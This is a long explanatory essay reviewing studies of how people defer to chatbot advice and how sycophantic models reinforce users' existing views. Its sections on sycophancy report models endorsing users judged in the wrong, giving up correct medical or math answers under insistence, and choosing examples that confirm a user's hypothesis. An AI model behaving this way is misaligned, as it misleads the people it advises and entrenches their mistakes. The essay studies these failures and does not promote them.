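Under the time limit, participants who used the chatbot at least twice correctly answered 71.3% of the questions it got right, far better than people without the chatbot managed in unlimited time. On questions the chatbot got wrong, they scored 12.1%. People under the time limit were not clearly more willing to accept wrong answers. They followed 72.3% of them, compared with 74.6% without a limit. In the pooled analysis, the time limit mainly affected people who rejected a wrong answer, because fewer of them went on to find the right one.

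The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether participants would think harder if they had a reason to. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

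Shaw and Nave emphasise that surrender persisted, and these participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers. But the researchers included feedback partly to see whether people were using a rule of thumb that AI is usually right, which they should use less after seeing the AI fail. Rejections of wrong answers doubled, so many participants probably were relying on something like that rule. The experiment can't show how much of the increase came from payment and how much from feedback, because the same group received both.

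### How good the AI has to be

With these results, we can use the break-even formula to calculate how often an AI has to be right to improve its users' performance.

| | Correct without AI | Correct when AI is right | Correct when AI is wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
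| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

In the first experiment, the chatbot had to be right more than 36% of the time for its users to benefit ((0.458 − 0.315) / (0.710 − 0.315) = 0.36). It was right about half the time, and roughly 51% of its users' answers were correct overall. Readers can easily miss this benefit when the experiment is presented as a warning. Like the students with the aid in the flight simulator, the chatbot users followed most of the wrong advice they received and still did better than people working alone.

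Payment and feedback raised the break-even point to 53% because people's unaided scores were much higher, not because they used the chatbot badly. They scored 63.3% with the chatbot, but because it was wrong half the time, it could do little to improve on their unaided scores. The two lower break-even points in the table are rough estimates, since the unaided figures in the third experiment come from a single question per person.

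If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time and participants in the first experiment had behaved the same way, they would have scored 69% (0.95 × 0.710 + 0.05 × 0.315). Anyone who copied all its answers would have scored 95%. With an AI that accurate, participants would lose far more by not consulting it than by believing its mistakes.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know the answer to a question can also decline to answer it. Shaw and Nave did not measure this, but it was the main outcome of five experiments with 3,132 participants in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026).

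The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash from the Chinese company StepFun, was wrong almost every time. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on Monica's vehicle but were often right about the rest.

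Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. In the first experiment, participants who wanted advice queried the model live. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in the replication and the later experiments the researchers showed one of three answers they had saved for each question. In the fourth experiment, the answer appeared automatically beside the question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results.

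| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (replication) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (AI answer shown automatically), no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
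| 4 (AI answer shown automatically), money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with the AI almost stopped declining to answer, whether or not they had asked for its advice. They attempted more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

Without money at stake, their accuracy was close to what they would have scored by copying every answer. Two of the 18 saved answers, a green turtle and a white football kit with blue trim, roughly matched answers the researchers would accept, so someone who copied everything would have scored up to 11%.

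In the groups with money at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining, so answering made money on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. At the rates in experiment 2, people without AI would have lost about 7 cents over the six questions, and people with AI about 38 cents.

The money made participants more cautious. They asked for advice slightly less often in experiments 2 and 3, where they had the choice, and gave more correct answers when AI was available. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. They conclude that AI changed people's willingness, but not their ability, to use their own judgement.

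They also argue that these results can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail on, and nobody told them afterwards which answers were wrong. Someone who has found that chatbots usually get facts about films right can reasonably believe one about a turtle, especially when there is no penalty for a wrong answer. The participants misjudged this AI on these questions, but they didn't necessarily reason poorly. It would be easier to fault them if they had seen it fail a few times first.

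### Confidence in answers from an AI

A person who follows wrong advice but feels unsure may still check it before acting. In Marcoccia and colleagues' second experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, people without AI averaged 29.6 and people with it averaged 75.9. When money was at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

Accounts of this result differ because they describe different groups. According to the paper's abstract, confidence nearly doubled, which fits the groups with money at stake. Capraro told IBM Think that it rose by a factor of 2.5, which fits the groups without.

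If we read the ratings as percentages, people without AI judged their own accuracy well. Those with no money at stake were 30% confident on average and right 28% of the time. With AI, they were 76% confident and right 10% of the time.

Shaw and Nave found a less dramatic pattern, but it is probably closer to ordinary use because their chatbot was sometimes right. In their first experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately. With the chatbot, their confidence rose from 77.5% to 82.2% and their accuracy from about 53% to 56%. On average, they were therefore overconfident by about 25 points with or without it.

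However, their confidence was practically the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. They were overconfident by about 8 points when it was right and about 44 when it was wrong. People who decide what to check by how sure they feel will therefore miss many of the AI's mistakes. More confident answers were somewhat more likely to be correct, with the odds of being right rising by 22% for each 10 points of confidence, but a user's confidence gives little warning that a particular reply is wrong.

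Some of this confidence may be justified from the user's point of view. Participants whose intuition matched the chatbot's answer had two sources in agreement, which is normally a reason to be more confident than with either alone. On the reasoning test, though, the researchers had made the wrong answers match the intuition, so the agreement was no evidence that the answer was right. Ordinary users can have a similar problem when a model repeats a popular misconception they share.

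### Planted errors and small stakes

One objection to these experiments, and to the medical ones, is that real chatbots are wrong much less often. Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to give wrong answers, and Marcoccia and colleagues had to look for questions their model would get wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues reply that they were trying to isolate what happens when an unreliable answer is available, not to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. Nave accepts that deferring is often right, telling The Capitol Forum that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it".

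Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but each one might be harder to catch. Participants who received feedback saw the chatbot fail repeatedly within seven questions, and they rejected more of its wrong answers. Someone whose chatbot is right 19 times out of 20 gets fewer reminders that it can be wrong, and its mistakes will probably come on difficult questions that she is less able to check. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

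Shaw adds that good results in one area may lead people to trust an AI in another. In his example for The Capitol Forum, someone starts by relying on a chatbot for computer code, finds that this works, and ends up asking it about mental health without noticing that it may be less reliable there. This is plausible, but each participant had only one short session, so the experiments can't show it happening.

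A second objection is that participants had little to lose. They were solving puzzles, such as one about a bat and a ball, and even the paid groups stood to earn only small sums. Payment improved answers in these experiments, unlike the bonus for checking greenhouse gas figures, so larger sums might have improved them further. Marcoccia and colleagues list this as an open question. The shop owner has far more at stake than any participant and will probably think harder before signing a lease. But she won't learn within seconds whether each answer is right, which was the other part of what helped people in the third experiment.

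### Whether surrender differs from automation bias

Surrender may just be a new name for automation bias, since following a chatbot's wrong answer on a puzzle one could have solved resembles a commission error. Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias concerns specific errors, whereas surrender is a broader disposition to depend on AI, in which people stop deliberating altogether. They also say that surrender includes adopting right answers without scrutiny, so it is not a kind of error.

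The second part of this reply is fair, and it makes the idea useful. A manager whose chatbot has always been right might have stopped thinking about her decisions long before one goes wrong, and counting errors would not reveal this. But the experiments do not show that people stopped deliberating. They mainly measured whether participants consulted the chatbot, followed it, got the answer right and felt confident. All of these results are compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's older, attention-based explanation.

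The name "System 3" is also disputable. Massimo Chiriatti and colleagues had already proposed calling AI "System 0" in 2024, and *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) uses their term to discuss similar concerns. More importantly, people have always been able to get answers from outside their own minds, so it is not obvious why a chatbot would count as a third system if a knowledgeable friend does not.

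The Capitol Forum asked whether people might surrender to a human expert in the same way. Nave replied that AI takes very little effort to use, never gets tired and is available at any hour. Shaw pointed out that a doctor or lawyer has one area of expertise, while people can consult an AI on almost anything. These are good reasons to expect surrender to be more common with AI, but they are not evidence that the mental process is different.

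Capraro also sees a difference in the process. He told IBM Think that people usually combine a human adviser's opinion with their own, while his participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether". In the research on human advice, people typically move only about a third of the way towards the adviser's estimate. But they have usually given their own estimate first, and they can settle on a number in between. Capraro's participants hadn't given a first answer, and they couldn't choose something halfway between a monkey and a cat. In the experiment with physicians that Sánchez described, the same wrong advice did similar harm whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues included a group that got the same wrong answers from a person, which would have been the most direct way to test whether AI advice affects people differently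 from human advice.

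## Confirmation bias and the AI that agrees

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the wrong answers in advance, so the participants' own beliefs had no effect on those answers. An ordinary chatbot's reply depends on what the user types, including any sign of what she already thinks. People already tend to look for support for their views, and a chatbot that adapts to those views can make that support easier to find.

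Confirmation bias can affect how a person searches for evidence, interprets it and weighs it. Suppose the shop owner has her heart set on a particular street. Her search is biased if she visits only on market day, when the street is busiest. Her interpretation is biased if she hears that a rival there has closed and takes this as good news, although it may mean that the street can't support a shop. Her weighing is biased if she gives more weight to a friend's encouragement than to the doubts of her accountant, who has watched several such shops fail. A chatbot can add directly to the biases in search and interpretation, because it supplies both facts and explanations of them.

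### Testing a hunch

The best-known demonstration of biased search is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would typically propose 8-10-12, learn that it fitted, and become more confident. But the rule was "increasing numbers", which 8-10-12 also fits. Proposing 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits Wason's rule but not the participant's.

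Psychologists call this habit positive testing, which means looking for cases that should occur if one's hunch is right. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that it is often sensible, as *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains. It works well when the thing to be explained is rare. Suppose the owner's card machine occasionally fails, and she suspects the freezer. If she switches the freezer on and the machine keeps working, she has some evidence against her hunch. She would learn much less by watching the machine with the freezer off, since the machine nearly always works anyway.

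Positive testing misleads when the hunch is a narrower version of the truth, as in Wason's puzzle. Every triple that fitted "increasing even numbers" also fitted "increasing numbers", so no positive test could fail. The owner would have the same problem if she believed that food shops succeed by stocking local cheese and checked only shops that stock it. If every food shop in the county is doing well, she will find only successes and never learn that the cheese is irrelevant. She can't easily tell whether her hunch is too narrow in this way.

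### How a question carries the user's view

People also reveal their hunches in the words they search with. Someone who thinks coffee is bad for them may type "caffeine health risks", while someone who thinks it is good may type "caffeine health benefits", and each gets pages that match. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that combining narrow searches with narrow results limits how far people change their minds. Price (2025), in *Journal Article*, reports that the evidence comes from 21 studies with 9,906 participants.

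Few of these people were trying to confirm what they believed. According to Scientific American, generally less than 10% knowingly chose one-sided terms, and the pattern was the same when they used ChatGPT or Bing's AI-assisted search. Asking people to allow for how narrow their searches were had little effect. Broader results, from either a search engine or a chatbot the researchers had built, did encourage them to update their beliefs.

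An AI can reinforce a user's beliefs without flattering her. As Urminsky explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?*, a system that optimises for relevance will pick out the part of the debate closest to the user's query, which can be the part that best supports what she already believes. If a shop owner asks why now is a good time to open a second shop, every reason in the reply may be true, but the reply may leave out the reasons to wait.

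Chatbot users often say which way they are leaning. To test how this affects the replies, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, wrote two standard opening messages for each of 30 decisions, one for each leaning, and sent them to GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o. They report a shift of 23 percentage points in the arguments the models raised. That figure adds the change in arguments for one option to the change in arguments for the other, so it is larger than the gap a user would notice. Their estimates imply that the models mentioned a given argument about 31% of the time when it supported the stated leaning and about 20% of the time when it opposed it.

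### Why models agree

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that chatbots are trained on people's preferences. Commonly, developers train a second model to predict which replies people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly with that model. If people even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot can learn to agree.

Batista and Griffiths list three other possible causes. A model may treat a stated belief as a request to verify it, and so look for supporting examples. It may continue in the direction the user has set because developers first trained it to predict plausible continuations of text. Some evidence also suggests that a user's opinion can, in the later stages of processing, override what a model has learned about the facts. All of these causes may operate together, and they would need different remedies. Better feedback from raters,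 for example, might not help much if a model misinterprets what the user wants.

### How often models agree

Measurements of sycophancy vary widely, partly because researchers mean different things by it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several forms: agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views and failing to question how they describe a situation. A model could score well on a test of one form and badly on a test of another.

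Early tests focused on facts. Batista and Griffiths cite work from 2025 in which Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7% of cases. Another group found that a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

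Advice is harder to score, because there is often no right answer to compare it with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026) measured what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user, including her actions and self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that she did what was right for her, it has contradicted her statement and still taken her side. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (*ELEPHANT*, 2026) define the same behaviour as excessive preservation of a user's desired self-image.

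The study in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues covered 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models did so 48% more on average (the paper's abstract gives the widely quoted figure of 49%). That means about 58% of the time if the increase is relative, or 87% if it is in percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, which suggests percentage points.

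The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by design. The models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one example, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

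The endorsement rate was 47% for 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent documents. However, these rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which for the typical model left 885 replies to the general questions and 1,432 to the harmful statements. Most replies apparently took no clear side, so the 47% does not mean that the models approved of nearly half the bad behaviour users described.

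In July 2026 *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which questions the human side of the comparison. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's point that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically." Friends have something to lose by telling someone she is wrong, unlike strangers on Reddit. Meng also warns that a less agreeable AI might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

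In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and her co-authors accept that no single baseline is right, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They defend comparing AI with people who have no stake in the dispute, since users often see AI as objective. They also got similar results using paid online participants instead of Reddit. Their defence seems fair for someone who wants a second opinion, like the shop owner, who can already get encouragement from her friends. But the comparison doesn't show that AI is more agreeable than the people she would otherwise have asked.

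### Patients who insist on a diagnosis

Medical exam questions have known answers, so researchers can use them to measure how much accuracy a model loses by agreeing with a user. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate patients in 1,273 cases taken from US medical licensing exam questions. In one version, the patient described the case even-handedly. In the other, the patient had settled on a plausible but wrong explanation, emphasised the details that supported it and played down the others without omitting them. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test chose one of four answers.

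| Model | Correct with an even-handed patient | Correct with an insistent patient |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing when the patient insisted, and 81% of its errors matched the patient's own diagnosis, compared with 47% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. But the researchers had given the patient the most plausible wrong option, so a rate somewhat above a third would not necessarily be due to the patient's insistence.

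OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, was hardly affected. But it did worse when it had to judge from a transcript of another model's consultation. With consultations by GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was right in 78.5% of cases when the patient was even-handed and 63.7% when the patient insisted. The patient's bias had affected the consultation itself, and a better reasoner could only partly correct for it afterwards. Telling the models to watch for bias in the patient's account helped some and harmed others. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects raised the accuracy of all six weaker models by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

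Zuo and colleagues call this a stress test and say it may overestimate the problem in routine use, where few patients are so fixed in their views. All the models also date from 2024 or earlier. The stronger ones lost much less accuracy, so current models may well lose even less on questions like these, which have a right answer. It is less clear that greater ability would help with the owner's question, because a capable model can find good arguments for either choice.

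No company commented directly on the study in *Science*, but Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work to reduce sycophancy, according to an Associated Press report in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. Claims of progress are hard to compare between companies because a less sycophantic model might flatter less, hold on to correct answers more firmly or give more balanced arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in one-sidedness over time, which is mildly reassuring but isn't evidence of improvement. On average, these models were about as one-sided as the chatbot in their main experiment.

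### How agreement can mislead a careful user

Batista and Griffiths argue that an agreeable AI can mislead even someone with no confirmation bias. In their model, a user forms a hypothesis from what she has seen and shares it with the AI. The AI gives her an example drawn from the cases her hypothesis predicts, rather than from the world. She updates her belief as if the example were independent evidence.

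She does this by Bayes' rule. For each hypothesis h, she multiplies her current probability by the chance of seeing the example d if h were true, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Suppose the true rule in a version of Wason's puzzle is "even numbers". After seeing 2-4-6, the user thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the rule is "increases by 2" and a 0.4 chance that it is "even numbers". For simplicity, assume that the narrow rule allows ten triples, all of them even, and that the broad rule allows a hundred, including those ten. If each triple a rule allows is equally likely, a triple that fits both rules has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the broad one.

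She tells the AI that she thinks the numbers increase by 2, and it offers 8-10-12. The narrow rule scores 0.6 × 1/10 = 0.06 and the broad one 0.4 × 1/100 = 0.004. Her belief in the narrow rule rises to 0.06 / 0.064, or about 0.94. A second such example, 10-12-14, raises it to about 0.99. If the AI had offered 2-8-14 instead, that triple would have ruled out the narrow rule immediately, because the rule doesn't allow it.

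Her arithmetic is correct, and her only mistake is about where the triple came from. A triple that fits both rules would be good evidence for the narrow one if it had come at random from the triples the true rule allows. But the AI was choosing examples to suit her hypothesis. If she had known that, she would have expected a triple like 8-10-12 whichever rule was true, and seeing it should not have changed her mind.

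The average belief of a large group of such users doesn't change. In the model, users state each hypothesis with a probability equal to their confidence in it, so out of 100 people who start with these beliefs, about 60 will say "increases by 2" and 40 will say "even numbers".

| User's stated rule | Triple from the AI | Number of users | Belief in "increases by 2" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increases by 2" | Fits both rules | 60 | 0.94 |
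| "Even numbers" | Fits both rules | 4 | 0.94 |
| "Even numbers" | Fits only "even numbers" | 36 | 0 |

The average belief in the narrow rule is still 0.60 (64 × 0.9375 / 100), but every user has become more certain of one rule or the other. If they continue this way, about 60 of them will end up practically certain of the wrong rule. An unbiased AI would draw its examples from the true rule whatever the user said. After one example, nine users in ten would have seen a triple that rules out "increases by 2", and the average belief in that rule would have fallen to 0.09.

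### The number puzzle with GPT-5.1

To test the model, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of the puzzle online with GPT-5.1-Chat. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants saw 2-4-6, stated a hypothesis about the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The AI then gave them another triple. They did this for three rounds. Unlike Wason's participants, they didn't propose triples, so any bias in the search came from the AI. Each participant used one of five versions of the AI.

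| What the AI did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even triples from a prepared list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave triples that broke the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% | – |
| Gave triples that fitted the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ran the game with no instructions on choosing triples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

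People who used the default model found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random triples, and became slightly more confident. People who used the version instructed to flatter them did no worse than those who used the default, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than praise, as the theory predicts.

In the comparison closest to the theory, participants found the rule more often with triples that broke their hypothesis than with triples that fitted it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The theory also does not obviously explain why random triples worked twice as well as triples chosen to prove the participant wrong. Perhaps a random triple broke several assumptions at once, such as those about the order of the numbers and the gaps between them.

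Batista and Griffiths also describe the default model as statistically equivalent to the version that always confirmed the hypothesis. But for discovery rates, they treated any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. That margin is twice the default group's discovery rate, so the test would have missed some large differences.

Drop-out was also uneven, with 16.1% of participants in the random-triples group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose triples always fitted. If people left because they were stuck, the random-triples group's results look better than they should. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Even if a sixth of that group had left and none of them would have found the rule, its discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

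Generalizing from this puzzle to a real decision is a bigger step. The median participant finished in under six minutes. Participants had no attachment to any rule and could learn about the correct one only from the AI, whereas the shop owner can go and count passers-by.

### Quarrels and political opinions

People care more about being right in a quarrel than in a number puzzle. Cheng and colleagues studied such quarrels in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed for a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

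After the live chats, people whose chatbot had taken their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

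Neither a warm, human-sounding style nor telling participants that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to these judgements. The content of the advice did affect them, especially among participants who thought the adviser was objective. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were about 13% more willing to return for advice, which gives developers a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

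All three experiments compared agreement with criticism, and none had a neutral group. The results therefore can't show how much the agreeable replies raised people's conviction and how much the critical ones lowered it. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues, included a neutral group. In *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, Hedrih (2026) describes the preprint's three experiments, which had 3,285 participants in total. The first used GPT-4o to discuss gun control, the second used GPT-5 to discuss abortion, immigration or universal healthcare, and the third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some participants talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views, some to one instructed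 to challenge them, and some to one that discussed cats and dogs.

Short conversations with the validating chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves more highly on traits such as intelligence and empathy. According to the abstract of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people saw these chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased. A user who relies on her sense of whether an AI is biased may therefore trust it most when it is biased in her favour.

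Accounts conflict about the effect of the chatbots that challenged users. The abstract reports that these chatbots made attitudes less extreme and less certain, whereas Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines* reports no such effect compared with the control group. The two accounts may describe different comparisons or different versions of the preprint. The discrepancy matters to anyone who hopes to protect their judgement by asking an AI to argue with them.

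In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated facts from validation. People's attitudes changed mainly because of one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the number puzzle, where flattery did less harm than the default model's choice of examples. A developer could therefore remove a chatbot's compliments and leave the more important bias in place.

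The first two experiments also included chatbots with no special instructions, which are closest to what people use at home. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, these had no effect on political attitudes. The increase in extremity came from chatbots that the researchers had told to agree.

### Thirty decisions with an ordinary chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the best evidence that ordinary sycophancy may do less harm than people expect. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, what earnings to forecast for a company and how much money to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chatted for a few minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and for others they went straight to their final choice.

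The researchers measured whether the chat pushed people with opposite leanings further apart. Suppose that without a chat, people who lean towards generosity would give the stranger $2.00 on average and people who lean the other way would give $0.50, a gap of $1.50. If the first group gave $1.80 after chatting and the second gave $0.70, the gap would have narrowed to $1.10, and the chatbot would have moved both groups away from their first leanings.

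The gap narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations on average. It narrowed significantly in ten of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in only one. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers before or alongside the study, and 82% predicted that AI would push people further apart.

The chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. About 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the participant's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. The other 38% supported the opposing side, and some of those arguments were probably new to the participant. On questions with a correct answer, chatting improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants also became more confident, even though the chat had on average moved them away from their initial views.

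A version instructed to make participants feel confident in their leaning gave fewer opposing arguments and narrowed the gap less than the ordinary chatbot did. Its effect on the gap was not clearly different from having no chat. Sycophancy therefore did influence people, but in the ordinary chatbot the useful information outweighed it. This also helps to explain the number puzzle. If an AI offers only examples that fit the user's hypothesis, she has nothing to correct it with, but a few opposing arguments may be enough to change her mind.

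A smaller study, *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025), also found no sign that AI makes confirmation bias worse. In its preliminary results, people's beliefs showed strong confirmation bias, and using AI did not significantly increase or reduce it.

The studies also seem to disagree about what users want, but they made different comparisons. Cheng's and Rathje's teams compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical or challenging one, and participants preferred the agreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary agreement with even more of it, and their participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. People may like about as much agreement as current chatbots already give them.

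Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had only just formed their leanings, on problems that someone else had set. A person who has quarrelled with her sister, or spent a year planning a second shop, has more invested in her view. She also decides what to tell the AI. The experiment's standard opening message described the problem fairly before it mentioned a leaning, but a shop owner writing her own message may leave out evidence against her plan, such as two quiet Saturdays.

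## How automation bias and confirmation bias combine

When an AI disagrees with its user, automation bias pushes her towards its answer and confirmation bias pushes her towards her own. When it agrees, both biases push her to keep her first answer, even if that answer is wrong.

The table shows what each bias predicts for a yes-or-no question on which the user already has a view.

| | AI agrees with her first view | AI disagrees with her first view |
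|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | She was right. Both biases lead her to keep a right answer. | She was wrong. Automation bias leads her to correct her mistake, and confirmation bias leads her to keep it. |
| **Advice is wrong** | She was wrong. Both biases lead her to keep a wrong answer. | She was right. Automation bias leads her to give up a right answer, and confirmation bias leads her to keep it. |

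Wrong advice that agrees with the user is the most dangerous of the four cases. Suppose the shop owner wrongly believes that a second shop would make money. If a chatbot tells her it would lose money, she may dismiss the warning, but she at least knows there is something to check. If the chatbot agrees with her, neither bias gives her a reason to check.

She was wrong before she asked, and the chatbot has not changed her answer. Many of the wrong answers that Shaw and Nave counted as surrender were probably of this kind. The harm depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she would have shown her figures to her accountant and now doesn't bother, the chatbot's agreement has kept her from being corrected. If she would have signed the lease anyway, it has done no harm. When wrong advice contradicts a correct first view, it does harm by changing the answer, and experimenters can count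 changed answers much more easily.

### How sycophancy adds to the most dangerous cases

Suppose a user's first answers to 100 yes-or-no questions are right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the questions. Now suppose training makes the AI sycophantic, so that it agrees with the user on half of the questions where it would otherwise have disagreed.

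| | AI that ignores her view | AI that gives in half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right and agrees | 56 | 63 |
| Right and disagrees | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong and disagrees | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong and agrees | 6 | 18 |

The AI's accuracy falls only from 80% to 75%, but it confirms a mistake on three times as many questions. Anyone who judged the AI only by its overall accuracy would miss most of the problem.

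The AI's agreement also becomes weaker evidence when it adapts its answers to hers. If its answers don't depend on her view, 56 of the 62 answers they agree on are right, so its agreement should raise her confidence from 70% to 90%. If it switches to her answer in half the cases where it would have disagreed, 63 of 81 are right, and her confidence should rise only to 78%. She can't tell from a single reply which kind of agreement she is getting, because both look the same.

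*How AI can fuel confirmation bias*, a preprint, suggests that agreement may not be the only problem, because sycophancy, personalization, a confident tone and ease of use might make AI especially good at producing elaborate justifications for what people already believe. A user who receives four reasons for her view may be harder to dissuade later than one who receives a simple yes. But the ordinary chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment raised enough opposing arguments to move people away from their first leanings, so assuming that a chatbot gives in half the time may be too pessimistic for many questions.

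Medical ethicists have argued about what a doctor should do when an AI agrees with her. In the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Kempt and Nagel proposed that an AI could serve as a second opinion unless its conclusion differed significantly from the doctor's, in which case she should consult another human. Jongsma and Sand replied that she should get a second human opinion whether or not the AI agreed.

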